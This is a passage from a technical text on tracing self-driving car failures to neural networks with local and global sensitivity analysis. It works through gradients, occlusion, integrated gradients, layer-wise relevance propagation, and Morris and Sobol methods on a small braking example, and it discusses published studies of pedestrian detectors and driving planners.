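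Later work has applied similar ideas to testing before accidents happen. Tang and colleagues build a graph of how the features of a scene affect the car's actions and lead to violations, and use it to choose new test scenes for Apollo. Their method found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best earlier method they tried. The 2026 papers by Elimelech and colleagues and by Yaacov and colleagues examine failures that have already occurred. ROCAS is of limited use for an end-to-end system. It can identify the object that triggered the accident, but it cannot trace the fault to a separate module because there are none, so the investigator has to analyse the network as a whole.

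## Measuring which inputs mattered at the moment of the decision

When investigators trace the failure to a neural network and the replay reproduces its logged output, they can use local sensitivity analysis to measure how much each input affected that output. Most of its methods give each input a score, called an attribution. For a camera image, investigators can colour each pixel by its attribution and overlay this heat map on the image.

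### Setting up the measurement

Investigators first have to choose which output to explain, which inputs to vary, how much to vary them and, for some methods, a reference input to compare with the input from the accident.

The output investigators measure should be a number that changes gradually, such as the score s behind the decision in the braking example. The decision itself is a yes or no, and a tiny change to an input hardly ever flips it, so every input would look irrelevant. For a network that plans a path, investigators could use the speed it planned for one second ahead.

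A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because she is not in the list of detected objects. A typical detector gives each of many candidate boxes a confidence for every class, then discards boxes with low confidence and boxes that duplicate a better one. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides this process into four steps and shows that a failure at any of them can make the detector miss an object. The output to explain is therefore the pedestrian confidence of the box closest to her, before the detector discards anything. If that confidence was high, a later step caused the miss, and analysing the confidence will not explain why.

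The inputs can be single pixels, patches, whole objects or all the readings of one sensor. A single pixel rarely matters on its own. Whole objects are easier to discuss in a report, but somebody has to outline them first.

The measured effect of an input can depend on how much the investigator changes it, as the braking example showed earlier. Per unit of pedestrian confidence, the effect on the accident's score is 0 for a rise of 0.1, 1 for a rise of 0.2 and 1.5 for a rise of 0.4. An investigator should use steps about as large as the sensor noise to find out whether noise could have changed the decision, and much larger steps to find out whether a better detector would have helped.

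### The gradient

The gradient uses the smallest possible step. For each input xᵢ it is the value that

[s(x with ε added to xᵢ) − s(x)] / ε

approaches as ε shrinks to zero. A computer does not need to try each input in turn. It runs the network forward once, stores the activations, and works backwards from the output by multiplying the weights along each connection. Wherever a unit was inactive, it multiplies by 0. In the braking example:

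1. The pedestrian-and-speed unit was inactive, so the gradient for both p and v is 2 × 0 × 1 = 0.
2. The glare unit was active, so the gradient for g is −1 × 1 × 1 = −1.

The gradient is therefore (0, 0, −1). Researchers call a map of such values, often without their signs, a saliency map.

One forward and one backward pass are enough for any number of inputs, whereas changing the inputs one by one takes far longer. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) changed them one by one for VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They raised one colour value of one pixel at a time and recorded how much the output of each block of layers changed. A picture of that size has 3,072 such values, while a camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million. The first block reacted differently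 to the three colours and the fourth reacted to them almost alike, which suggests that the later layers depend more on shape and texture. But the researchers concede that they could draw few firm conclusions from the sensitivity maps.

A gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed, not how the network produced the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars, where the gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car" but not what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a picture of a partly hidden rooster. The gradient can be large for the pixels that cover the bird, because changing them could reveal more of it, even though the network did not use those pixels to recognise the rooster.

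The same thing happens in the braking example. With no glare, a speed of 0.7 and a pedestrian confidence of 1, the score is 1.4 and the car brakes. If the confidence is 0.4 instead, the score is 0.2 and the car drives on. The gradient is (2, 2, 0) both times, so it cannot explain the different decisions.

The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. In the accident, pedestrian confidence was so low that small changes in it did not affect the output, so its gradient was also zero. Only glare had a nonzero gradient, yet removing all the glare would not have made the car brake, and raising pedestrian confidence to 0.6 would have.

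Gradients can also change abruptly. With speed at 0.7, the gradient for p is 0 when confidence is 0.29 and 2 when it is 0.31. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) attributes such jumps to the multiplication by 0 or 1 at each unit, which makes the result valid only very close to the case examined.

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. If the noise on each input in the braking example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the pedestrian-and-speed unit becomes active in about 24 per cent of the noisy copies. The average gradient is then roughly (0.48, 0.48, −0.84), so pedestrian confidence now appears to matter. With a standard deviation of 0.02, however, the average is still practically (0, 0, −1), so the investigator has to justify the amount of noise.

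### Occlusion

Occlusion means covering part of the input and measuring what happens to the output. The attribution of part i is

aᵢ = s(x) − s(x with part i replaced)

The investigator divides the image into patches, replaces one with grey, black or a blurred copy, runs the network, then restores the patch and moves to the next. This takes one run per patch plus one for the untouched image, so a 1920 by 1080 image divided into patches of 60 by 60 pixels needs 577 runs. The method does not require access to the network's weights.

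In the braking example, replacing each input with 0 gives an attribution of −0.1 to glare and 0 to the others. Replacing pedestrian confidence with 1 instead raises the score to 1.3, which gives pedestrian confidence an attribution of −1.4. The attributions therefore depend as much on the replacement value as on which input the investigator replaces.

Covering one part at a time can count a joint effect twice. In the case with a clearly detected pedestrian, where p is 1, v is 0.7 and g is 0, the score is 1.4. Setting either p or v to 0 brings the score down to 0, so each input receives 1.4 and together they receive 2.8, twice the score. The method can also undercount. If a detector can recognise a person from either the head or the legs, covering only one of them changes little, so neither seems to matter.

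Covering several parts at once reduces this problem. D-RISE, a method from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), covers random combinations of areas and runs the detector on each masked image. It multiplies the confidence of each detected box by its overlap with the box under investigation, takes the highest product as the response, and calculates for each location

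importance = (sum of the responses to the masks that left the location visible) / (number of masks × chance that a mask leaves it visible)

Areas that usually raise the response when they are visible therefore score highly.

An investigator can apply the method to a missed object by drawing the box where the detector should have placed it. According to the paper, if the map highlights parts of the object, the detector responded to them and probably lost the object in later processing. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features. In the paper's example of a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, has a similar case in which the map highlighted the tank and right throttle of a missed motorcycle. The detector had given the motorcycle a confidence of 0.13, below the 0.5 needed to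 count as a detection. The investigator would then have to ask why these parts raised the confidence so little, which the map does not explain.

A masked picture is also unlike anything a camera records. A detector could classify a grey square on the road as an obstacle, so its output may change because of the square itself rather than what it covers.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat stretches. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by the distance each input has moved:

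aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x, and the integral is the average gradient along that line. The attributions always add up to s(x) − s(x′), the difference in output between the two cases. Researchers call this property completeness.

A natural reference for the accident is the same approach with a clearly detected pedestrian and no glare. Its inputs are p = 1, v = 0.7 and g = 0, which give a score of 1.4. At a fraction α of the way from this reference to the accident, pedestrian confidence is 1 − 0.8α and glare is 0.6α.

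1. The sum in the pedestrian-and-speed unit is 0.7 − 0.8α, which is positive for the first 87.5 per cent of the way. The gradient for p is 2 on that stretch and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1.75.
2. Pedestrian confidence falls by 0.8, which gives it an attribution of −0.8 × 1.75 = −1.4.
3. Glare exceeds 0.5 only in the last sixth of the way. Its gradient there is −1, so it averages −1/6, and the attribution is 0.6 × (−1/6) = −0.1.
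4. Speed does not change and receives 0.

The total of −1.5 is the difference between the accident's score of −0.1 and the reference's 1.4. Low pedestrian confidence accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Nobody can solve the integral for a real network by hand, so the computer calculates the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to approximate the integral within 5 per cent, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total against the difference in output. In the braking example, ten points give −1.28 for pedestrian confidence and −0.12 for glare, so the total is 0.1 short. With 100 points, the values are −1.392 and −0.102, and the total is 0.006 short. An investigator can include this check in the report, and anybody with the network can repeat it.

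### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, until it reaches the network's inputs. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢ is the activation or input that feeds into it, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Each input thus receives a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the unit's sum. If that sum is close to zero the shares become enormous, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, as the gradient does, but it also needs access to every layer.

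In the case with a clearly detected pedestrian, the score of 1.4 comes entirely from the pedestrian-and-speed unit. Pedestrian confidence contributes 1 to that unit's input and speed contributes 0.7, so pedestrian confidence receives 1/1.7 of the score, or 0.82, and speed receives the remaining 0.58. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference give the same numbers.

In the accident, LRP divides a score of −0.1. The pedestrian-and-speed unit contributed nothing to that score, so the whole −0.1 goes to glare. LRP is useful for finding what produced an output, but here the pedestrian did not raise the score, so LRP has almost nothing to divide. The result also depends on how the investigator treats the biases. If the investigator also assigns a share to the glare unit's bias of −0.5, glare receives −0.6 and the bias receives +0.5.

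The way a programmer arranges the calculation can also change the result. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give identical outputs for every input:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks give 1. With the basic rule, LRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of the first network, but 2 and −1 to the inputs of the second. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Engineers often merge or rearrange layers to make a network run faster on a car's computer, so an investigator who uses LRP should state exactly which version of the network they analyzed.

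LRP has advantages in practice. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares it with gradients on a network that plays a video game with a ball. The gradient maps followed the general area of the ball without centring on it, and they did not show changes in the network's playing strategy that LRP did show. Several of the paper's authors helped develop LRP, so the comparison is not neutral.

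LRP also assigns a relevance score to every unit inside the network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes HUDD, a tool that uses these scores to group the images a network got wrong, so that engineers can look for a common cause. After an accident, investigators could use these groups to check whether the failure resembles earlier ones from testing.

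### Choosing the reference input

The table compares the methods on the accident. Each result lists the attributions of p, v and g in that order.

| Method | Needs the weights? | Cost | All-zero reference | Clear pedestrian, no glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | (0, 0, −1), uses no reference | Same |
| Occlusion | No | 1 run per part, plus 1 | (0, 0, −0.1) | (−1.4, 0, −0.1) |
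| Integrated gradients | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | (0, 0, −0.1) | (−1.4, 0, −0.1) |
| LRP, basic rule | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | (0, 0, −0.1), uses no separate reference | Same |

With integrated gradients, changing the reference moves almost all of the explanation from glare to pedestrian confidence, although the network and the accident stay the same. Both results are correct. The all-zero input represents an empty road with no closing speed and no glare, and its score is 0. The accident's score was slightly lower because of glare. But the car drives on in both cases, so comparing them cannot show why it failed to brake for a pedestrian.

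Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. The attributions then divide the whole score among the pixels, which is useful for finding out why a network called a picture a fireboat. But this is poor advice when investigating a failure to act, because the all-zero reference, which follows it exactly, leaves only 0.1 to divide.

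*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows the same effect with the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients assigns half of the output to each input if the reference is (0, 0), but all of it to the second input if the reference is (1, 0), because only the second input then differs from the reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the reference with the result.

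An investigator should also justify the choice of reference by the question being investigated. If the question is why the car did not brake, the reference should be a case in which the car brakes, and whatever is not in question should stay as it was in the accident. Suppose the reference has a clear pedestrian and no glare, but also a speed of 1 instead of the accident car's 0.7. Integrated gradients then assign about −1.45 to pedestrian confidence, −0.55 to speed and −0.1 to glare. Speed gets a negative score only because the accident car was approaching more slowly than the reference car, but the score makes speed seem to have contributed to the failure, and an investigator might waste time on it.

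In images, a completely black pixel always receives an attribution of zero when the reference is black, because it does not differ from the reference. A pedestrian in black clothes at night could therefore almost vanish from the map. Sarpong and Commey also warn that the straight line from the reference may pass through inputs unlike any in the training data. The midpoint between two different street scenes is a double exposure, whereas the midpoint between a black image and a street scene is just a dim street scene. Some methods blur the image gradually or average the results over many real references. Averaging reduces the dependence on one odd choice, but if most of the references show empty roads, it has the same fault as the all-zero input.

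The accident recording may contain a good reference. In Tempe, the software labelled the pedestrian a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact and an unknown object 1.5 seconds before. With access to the classifier, an investigator could have used the earlier view as the reference and measured which areas of the later view lowered the bicycle score. Investigators who choose several defensible references before looking at the maps, and run the analysis with each, can see how much the result depends on the reference.

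### Results on detectors and driving networks

Recent studies have applied these methods to much larger networks. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) examined YOLOv8s, a widely used object detector, on 600 pedestrians from two sets of street recordings, PIE and JAAD. For each pedestrian, D-RISE was run five times with 2,000 random masks, so each explanation required 10,000 detector runs. The comparison method, EigenCAM, needs only one run. It computes a map from the activations of a late layer, but the map is not specific to the class or box under investigation.

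To compare the maps, Florez-Zela blacked out the pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how strongly the detector still responded. If a map is right, the response should collapse early. The average score was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, where lower is better. By this measure, the large number of runs produced a better map. However, weak detections get low scores partly because they have less response to lose, and the correlation between the D-RISE score and detection strength was 0.76. Among detections of similar strength, D-RISE did somewhat worse on PIE than on JAAD through most of the range, so a good result on one set of streets does not guarantee the same quality elsewhere.

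The study covers only pedestrians the detector had found. Florez-Zela started with 6,000 pedestrians from each set and counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.001, far below what a car would normally act on. The detector still missed or too inaccurately boxed 2,867 of the 12,000. The study excludes these cases, although they are the ones an accident investigator would most want to understand.

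In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three end-to-end networks that plan a car's path from six cameras. They divided the images into small regions and looked for those that mattered most to the planned path. A set of regions scored well if the path stayed nearly the same when only those regions were visible and changed a lot when they were hidden. To save time, they ranked large groups of regions first and then the regions within each group.

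One explanation took about 3 minutes for GenAD, 4 for BridgeAD and 21 for UniAD. A more thorough search took 106 minutes for UniAD. These times are too long for a warning system in a moving car but acceptable after an accident, when investigators may have months to examine only a few moments.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps could be used to identify risky plans. They measured how concentrated the attribution was overall, within each camera image and across the cameras. No car drove the plans, so a plan counted as a collision if its path crossed the recorded position of an obstacle. Given one collision plan and one collision-free plan, the combined measures ranked the collision plan as riskier about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and between 55 and 64 per cent for measures of the number and position of objects in view. An unusually concentrated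 map gives an investigator a reason to look more closely at a decision, but it does not establish what went wrong.

*TuringPAI* (2026), which presents a driving model with seven cameras, uses the maps less formally. It compares integrated-gradients maps from two versions of the model's vision component during left turns. In the daytime scene, both maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. One also shows attribution around another road user at the front left, which the paper cautiously interprets as a possible extra cue. Testing whether the planned path depended on that road user would require removing them from the image and running the model again.

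Attributions can also reveal faults nobody was looking for. In *Explaining Crash Predictions on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues studied a network that the insurer Generali uses to recognise crashes from a car's speed and acceleration, so that an operator can call the driver. About 30 per cent of its alarms in testing were false. The researchers calculated attributions for 81,173 recordings with a method related to integrated gradients, using references taken from the data, and averaged the attributions for each point in time.

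Most of the attribution fell around the 500th acceleration reading, with another sharp peak near the 100th, where two signals with different sampling rates were joined. This join pushed the network towards reporting a crash even when there had been none. Spinnato and colleagues call it a possible defect. The peak appeared in an average over many recordings, and an investigator with only one recording might have taken it for noise. Comparing the accident with many uneventful cases is therefore worth the extra computing time.

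### Reading a heat map

A heat map shows where changes to an image affected the chosen output, according to one method and, if the method needs it, one reference image. It often suggests what to test next. If the strongest attribution for a braking score is on a reflection in a shop window, the investigator can remove the reflection and rerun the network. If it is on the pedestrian, at least some information about her probably reached the output.

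A heat map does not show which property of an area mattered. In the simulated roundabout described earlier, a driving network stopped the car because a red truck resembled a red traffic light. A heat map would probably have highlighted the truck, but an investigator would still have had to repaint it to find out whether its colour or its shape was responsible. A highlighted pedestrian also does not prove that the network classified her as a pedestrian. The Tempe software changed its label for the same woman, and the map for "vehicle" could have highlighted her as brightly as the map for "bicycle".

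The colours can also mislead. Many programs scale them so that the highest value in each image is bright red, which makes a map for a confidence of 0.02 look as strong as one for 0.98. Maps without signs don't show whether an area raised or lowered the output. In an eye-disease network that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the edges of lesions raised the score while their interiors lowered it, and an unsigned map would have shown both as important. Investigators should therefore publish the output, the reference's output and the signed total for each relevant area with the map. With integrated gradients, they can add up the values of the pixels inside the pedestrian's outline and state how much of the difference in score is attributed to that area.

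An area without colour may still have influenced the decision. The gradient may be flat there, the area may look the same in the reference image, or another part of the image may supply the same information. The map may also cover only some of the input. *TuringPAI*'s driving model receives four successive frames, but the published maps show only the last, so a pedestrian who affected the planned path through an earlier frame might not appear on them.

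## Measuring sensitivity across the range of possible conditions

Gradients, occlusion and the other methods described so far start from one recorded case and treat the record as exact. But a radar measures distance with some error, a camera's clock may run a few milliseconds late, and investigators may have to estimate a lost reading from skid marks or witness statements. They therefore have to explain a range of possible accidents rather than one, which requires global sensitivity analysis.

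After a perfect replay, investigators know exactly which numbers the network received but not how far those numbers were from the true values, so they still have to vary the inputs within the sensors' margin of error.

### Why changing one input at a time is not enough

In the braking example, raising pedestrian confidence to 0.3 or speed to 0.9 alone did not make the car brake, but raising both did. Suppose the investigator knows only that confidence was between 0.1 and 0.3 and speed between 0.6 and 0.9. Testing these limits one at a time would wrongly suggest that the car would not have braked at any values in those ranges.

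With more inputs, changing one at a time misses almost everything. Scale each input so that its range runs from −1 to 1, with the best estimate at 0. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. An investigator who changes one input at a time never leaves the ball that just fits inside this cube, because the combinations in which several inputs are extreme together lie in the corners. The ball fills about 52 per cent of the cube in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, it fills

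(π⁵ / 120) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 per cent. Even that is generous, since the investigator tests only ten lines through the ball.

### The Morris method

Trying every combination is impossible for more than a few inputs. With 20 inputs and only two values for each, there are already more than a million combinations. The statistician Max Morris proposed a cheaper method in 1991, which still changes one input at a time but does so from many different starting points:

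1. Choose a range for each input and a step Δ, for example half the range.
2. Pick a random starting point and run the network.
3. Change one input by Δ, run the network again, and divide the change in output by Δ. The result is called an elementary effect.
4. Leave that input at its new value and change the next one, until every input has changed once. This completes one path.
5. Repeat the procedure from other starting points, changing the inputs in a different order.

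The elementary effect of input i is

dᵢ = [s(x with Δ added to xᵢ) − s(x)] / Δ

A path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so M paths take M(k + 1) runs. For 20 inputs and 10 paths, that is 10 × 21 = 210 runs.

Here is one path through the braking example with a step of 0.5:

| Step | p | v | g | Score s | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Raise p | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
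| Raise v | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise g | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

On this path, pedestrian confidence seems to have no effect. On a second path that starts at the same point but raises speed first, speed has an effect of 0 and pedestrian confidence has an effect of 2.

The investigator then calculates three numbers for each input: the mean μ of its elementary effects, the mean μ* of their absolute values, and their standard deviation σ, which measures how much they vary. Over these two paths, pedestrian confidence and speed each have a μ of 1 and a σ of about 1.4, while glare has a μ of −0.8 and a σ of 0.

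If μ* is close to zero, the input hardly matters. If μ* is large and σ is small, the input has much the same effect everywhere. A large σ means that the effect depends on the other inputs or on the input's own value, but the method does not show which. Comparing μ with μ* is useful because effects of +2 and −2 cancel out in μ, so μ alone could make an important input look irrelevant.

Two paths are too few for a reliable result. The effect of glare varies, since a path that raises glare from 0 to 0.5 gives an effect of 0 instead of −0.8, yet the two paths gave a σ of 0. The method can miss an input that matters only in a small part of the range. It does not mark an input as important if the network ignores it, because such an input has an elementary effect of zero on every path. Investigators can therefore use the method to screen a long list of inputs and then study the remaining ones more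 closely.

### Sobol indices

For a more exact result, investigators can calculate Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. These divide the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index of input i is the share of the variance due to that input alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[s | xᵢ]) / Var(s)

Here E[s | xᵢ] is the average score when xᵢ has a fixed value and all the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot as xᵢ changes, the index is large. The total-effect index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

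Tᵢ = E[Var(s | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(s)

The braking example is simple enough to work out exactly. Assume that the three inputs are independent and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

1. For a fixed pedestrian confidence p, the average score over all speeds and glare values is p² − 0.125.
2. As p varies, this average has a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089.
3. The score as a whole has a variance of about 0.248, so the first-order index of p is 0.089 / 0.248, or about 0.36.
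4. Speed enters the formula in the same way as p, so its index is also about 0.36.
5. Glare contributes a variance of about 0.026, which gives it an index of about 0.10.
6. The three indices add up to about 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is the interaction between pedestrian confidence and speed.

The total-effect index is 0.54 for both pedestrian confidence and speed. For glare it is still 0.10, because glare does not interact with any other input in this network.

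For a real network, the computer estimates the indices from random samples. It draws two sets of N random cases, A and B. For each input i, it also makes a mixed set, in which input i comes from B and everything else from A. It then runs the network on all of these sets and calculates

Sᵢ ≈ Σ s(B) × [s(mixed) − s(A)] / (N × Var(s))

Tᵢ ≈ Σ [s(A) − s(mixed)]² / (2N × Var(s))

where the sums run over the N cases. The second formula is easy to follow: a case in A and its mixed counterpart differ only in input i, so any difference between their scores is due to that input. There are k + 2 sets in total, so 20 inputs and 1,000 base samples require 1,000 × 22 = 22,000 runs. If each run needs a 30-second simulation, that takes more than seven and a half days on one computer, compared with under two hours for the 210 runs of the Morris method.

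### From the average back to the accident

These indices describe how the network behaves across all the conditions in the chosen range, so they do not show what determined its decision in this accident. In the braking example, they average over clearly visible pedestrians, dark roads and very low speeds, and the car brakes in a third of these cases. Glare has the smallest index, yet it was the only input that moved the score away from zero in the accident. The indices also have no sign, so they do not show whether an input made braking more or less likely.

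Investigators can make the analysis specific to the accident by varying each input only within the measurement error around its recorded value. The table compares results for the full range with results for errors of up to 0.15 and up to 0.05 in each of the accident's three inputs.

| Share of the score's variance | Full range | Accident ± 0.15 | Accident ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0 |
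| v alone | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0 |
| g alone | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1 |
| p and v together | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cases in which the car brakes | 33% | 1% | 0% |

If no input was wrong by more than 0.05, the car would have driven on in every case, so measurement error did not cause the failure to brake. With errors of up to 0.15, the car would have braked in about 1 per cent of cases, all with a pedestrian confidence above 0.275 and a speed above 0.775.

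In the middle column, glare accounts for more than half of the variance in the score, but most of that variation is far below the braking threshold, where it doesn't change the decision. The investigator can repeat the analysis using the decision as the output, with 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it does not. Pedestrian confidence and speed then account for about 5 per cent of the variance each, glare accounts for about 1.5 per cent, and combinations of inputs account for the remaining 88 per cent or so. A yes-or-no output works here because the samples fall on both sides of the threshold, although it is a poor choice for studying tiny changes around one case. Because braking is so rare, the analysis needs many samples to include enough examples of it.

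Choosing the ranges requires judgement about the evidence, so investigators should give a reason for each one. A wider range usually gives an input a larger share of the variance. Someone who wanted to blame glare could increase its share by letting it vary from 0 to 1 while keeping the other inputs close to their recorded values.

### Inputs that vary together

Sobol indices divide the variance cleanly only if the inputs are independent, and on the road they often aren't. For instance, glare makes pedestrians harder to detect, and drivers slow down in fog.

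In an extreme version of the braking example, glare completely determines pedestrian confidence, which is always 1 − g. The network's formula stays the same, but the first-order index of glare rises from 0.10 to 0.58. Pedestrian confidence has the same index, since either value determines the other, and speed has an index of 0.28. The three indices now add up to about 1.45, so they are no longer shares of a whole. The total-effect index of glare is 0, because glare cannot vary once pedestrian confidence is fixed. Glare therefore appears to be one of the most important inputs by its first-order index but irrelevant by its total-effect index.

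A variable can have a high first-order index even if the network never receives it. For example, if glare affects braking and the outside temperature rises and falls with glare, temperature will also appear to affect braking.

If investigators ignore the correlation and sample the inputs independently, the samples include impossible cases, such as blinding glare with a perfectly confident detector, and the network's behaviour in these cases affects the result. Treating correlated inputs as a group is often better. In the extreme example, glare and pedestrian confidence together account for 0.58 of the variance, speed for 0.28 and their interaction for 0.14, which again adds up to 1. Investigators can also vary the common cause, such as the angle of the sun, and calculate the dependent inputs from it.

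### Sensor errors in a driving planner

In *Transparente Verhaltensentscheidungen automatisierter Fahrzeuge*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Henze (2023) used the Morris method to trace how errors in a car's perception affect its driving decisions. The planner was a pair of traffic models written as formulas, not a neural network. One set the car's acceleration from its speed and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the other decided when to change lanes. The Morris method needs only inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a neural network.

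In the main experiment, a simulated car caught up with a slower vehicle and began to overtake it after 2 seconds. Henze analysed 51 moments over 5 seconds. For each moment, the simulation supplied the true situation, and Henze made 300 noisy versions of it by adding random errors to five inputs: the car's own speed, and the distance and speed of both the vehicle ahead and a vehicle behind in the left lane. Typical errors were 0.1 m/s for the car's own speed, 1 m/s for the other speeds, 1 metre for the distance ahead and 0.5 metres for the distance behind. The analysis has restricted ranges because all the samples stay close to one known situation.

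Half a second into the run, the planner stayed in its lane when it received the true values, but it would have changed lanes in 71 of the 300 noisy versions. The car's own speed had a large influence at all three moments Henze examined in detail. The vehicle behind in the left lane had no influence at half a second, but at 3.9 seconds, a smaller distance to it would have led the car to abandon the manoeuvre. Because an input can become important within seconds, investigators should analyse several moments before an impact rather than only the last one.

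Henze then searched for the largest errors the planner could tolerate, setting a limit on how often its acceleration differed from the expected value by more than 0.8 m/s². Just before the lane change, between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, the tolerable errors fell to the smallest values the search allowed, 1 centimetre for distances and 1 centimetre per second for speeds. Henze concluded that the planner was not robust enough at this point. After an accident, a result like this would be a reason to look for the fault in the planner instead of the sensors.

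The search also showed the danger of treating inputs as independent. Outside that short interval, it allowed an error of more than 40 metres in the car's own position. Henze explains that the planner used the position only to calculate the distances to other vehicles, but the simulation added errors to the position and the distances separately. A wrong position therefore never led to a wrong distance in the simulation, although it could in a real car.

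To save computing time, Henze developed a rule that stops sampling an input once its μ, μ* and σ have settled. For the overtaking manoeuvre, the rule reduced the number of elementary effects from 76,500 to 51,884, with similar results. It started from at least 50 samples, because earlier studies had found that 4 to 10 gave poor estimates. An investigator who can run only 10 paths should therefore treat the ranking of the inputs as provisional.

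Henze also had a program turn the results into sentences about the car's behaviour, and suggests using it to analyse critical incidents. If the sign of an input's effect was uncertain, the program could add "probably". In an online study, 31 experts and 31 laypeople rated the sentences. Those that named the important inputs, their effects and the relevant traffic rules did not score significantly differently from explanations written by a person. Some participants said that "probably" unsettled them, although it reflected the uncertainty in the results.

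### Finding interactions in ReLU networks

Sobol indices can show that two inputs interact, but they need many runs. A quicker approach is to compute the second derivative ∂²s/∂p∂v, which is the rate at which the gradient of s with respect to pedestrian confidence p changes as speed v rises. If it is positive, higher speed strengthens the effect of pedestrian confidence.

Second derivatives fail to detect interactions in networks that use the activation function max(0, …), called ReLU. The output of such a network, plotted against its inputs, consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. In the braking example, the gradient with respect to pedestrian confidence is 0 below the edge at p + v = 1 and 2 above it. The second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the edge, where it does not exist, even though the two inputs clearly interact.

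Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, in *Second Glance* (2024), tried to solve this with a second network:

1. They trained a ReLU network on the original task.
2. They calculated its gradient for every case in the data.
3. They trained a second network, which included smooth activation functions, to predict these gradients from the same inputs.
4. They calculated the gradient of the second network and used it as an estimate of the first network's second derivatives.

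In the braking example, a second network of this kind would replace the jump from 0 to 2 with a slope, which would show that speed strengthens the effect of pedestrian confidence. The steepness of the slope would depend partly on how the second network was built and trained.

The researchers tested the method on 41,188 records from a bank's telephone marketing and 30,162 records of personal income, using five inputs from each. The second network predicted the gradients fairly well, with R² scores of 0.914 and 0.826, where 1 would be perfect. These scores don't show that the second network's own slopes are right, since two curves can be close together and still have different slopes.

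Shahid and colleagues checked the interactions by comparing their signs with the signs given by SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The signs agreed in 45.4 per cent of cases for the bank data and 50.4 per cent for the income data. The researchers regard this as validation and put the probability of such a match by chance at about 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the probability that a dozen or so particular signs all agree. Random signs would agree about half the time, so the comparison provides no evidence that the method works. The test was also weak because the SHAP values came from a different model, made up of decision trees, which could have learned different interactions.

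There are other ways to deal with the zero second derivatives. Shahid and colleagues mention Integrated Hessians, which replaces ReLU with a smooth function after training, and SmoothHess, which averages over random noise much as SmoothGrad does for gradients. For a few inputs, an investigator can simply run the original network four times and calculate

s(both changed) − s(only p changed) − s(only v changed) + s(neither changed)

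Suppose we start from the accident and raise pedestrian confidence by 0.1 and speed by 0.2. The score with both changes, minus the score with each change alone, plus the unchanged score, is 0.3 − (−0.1) − 0.1 + (−0.1) = 0.2. The two changes together add 0.2 more to the score than the sum of their separate effects. Checking all 190 pairs among 20 inputs takes 211 runs: one for the unchanged case, 20 for the single changes and 190 for the pairs. Like the gradient, the result applies to one case and one size of step, so it is worth repeating the test from several starting points within the measurement error.

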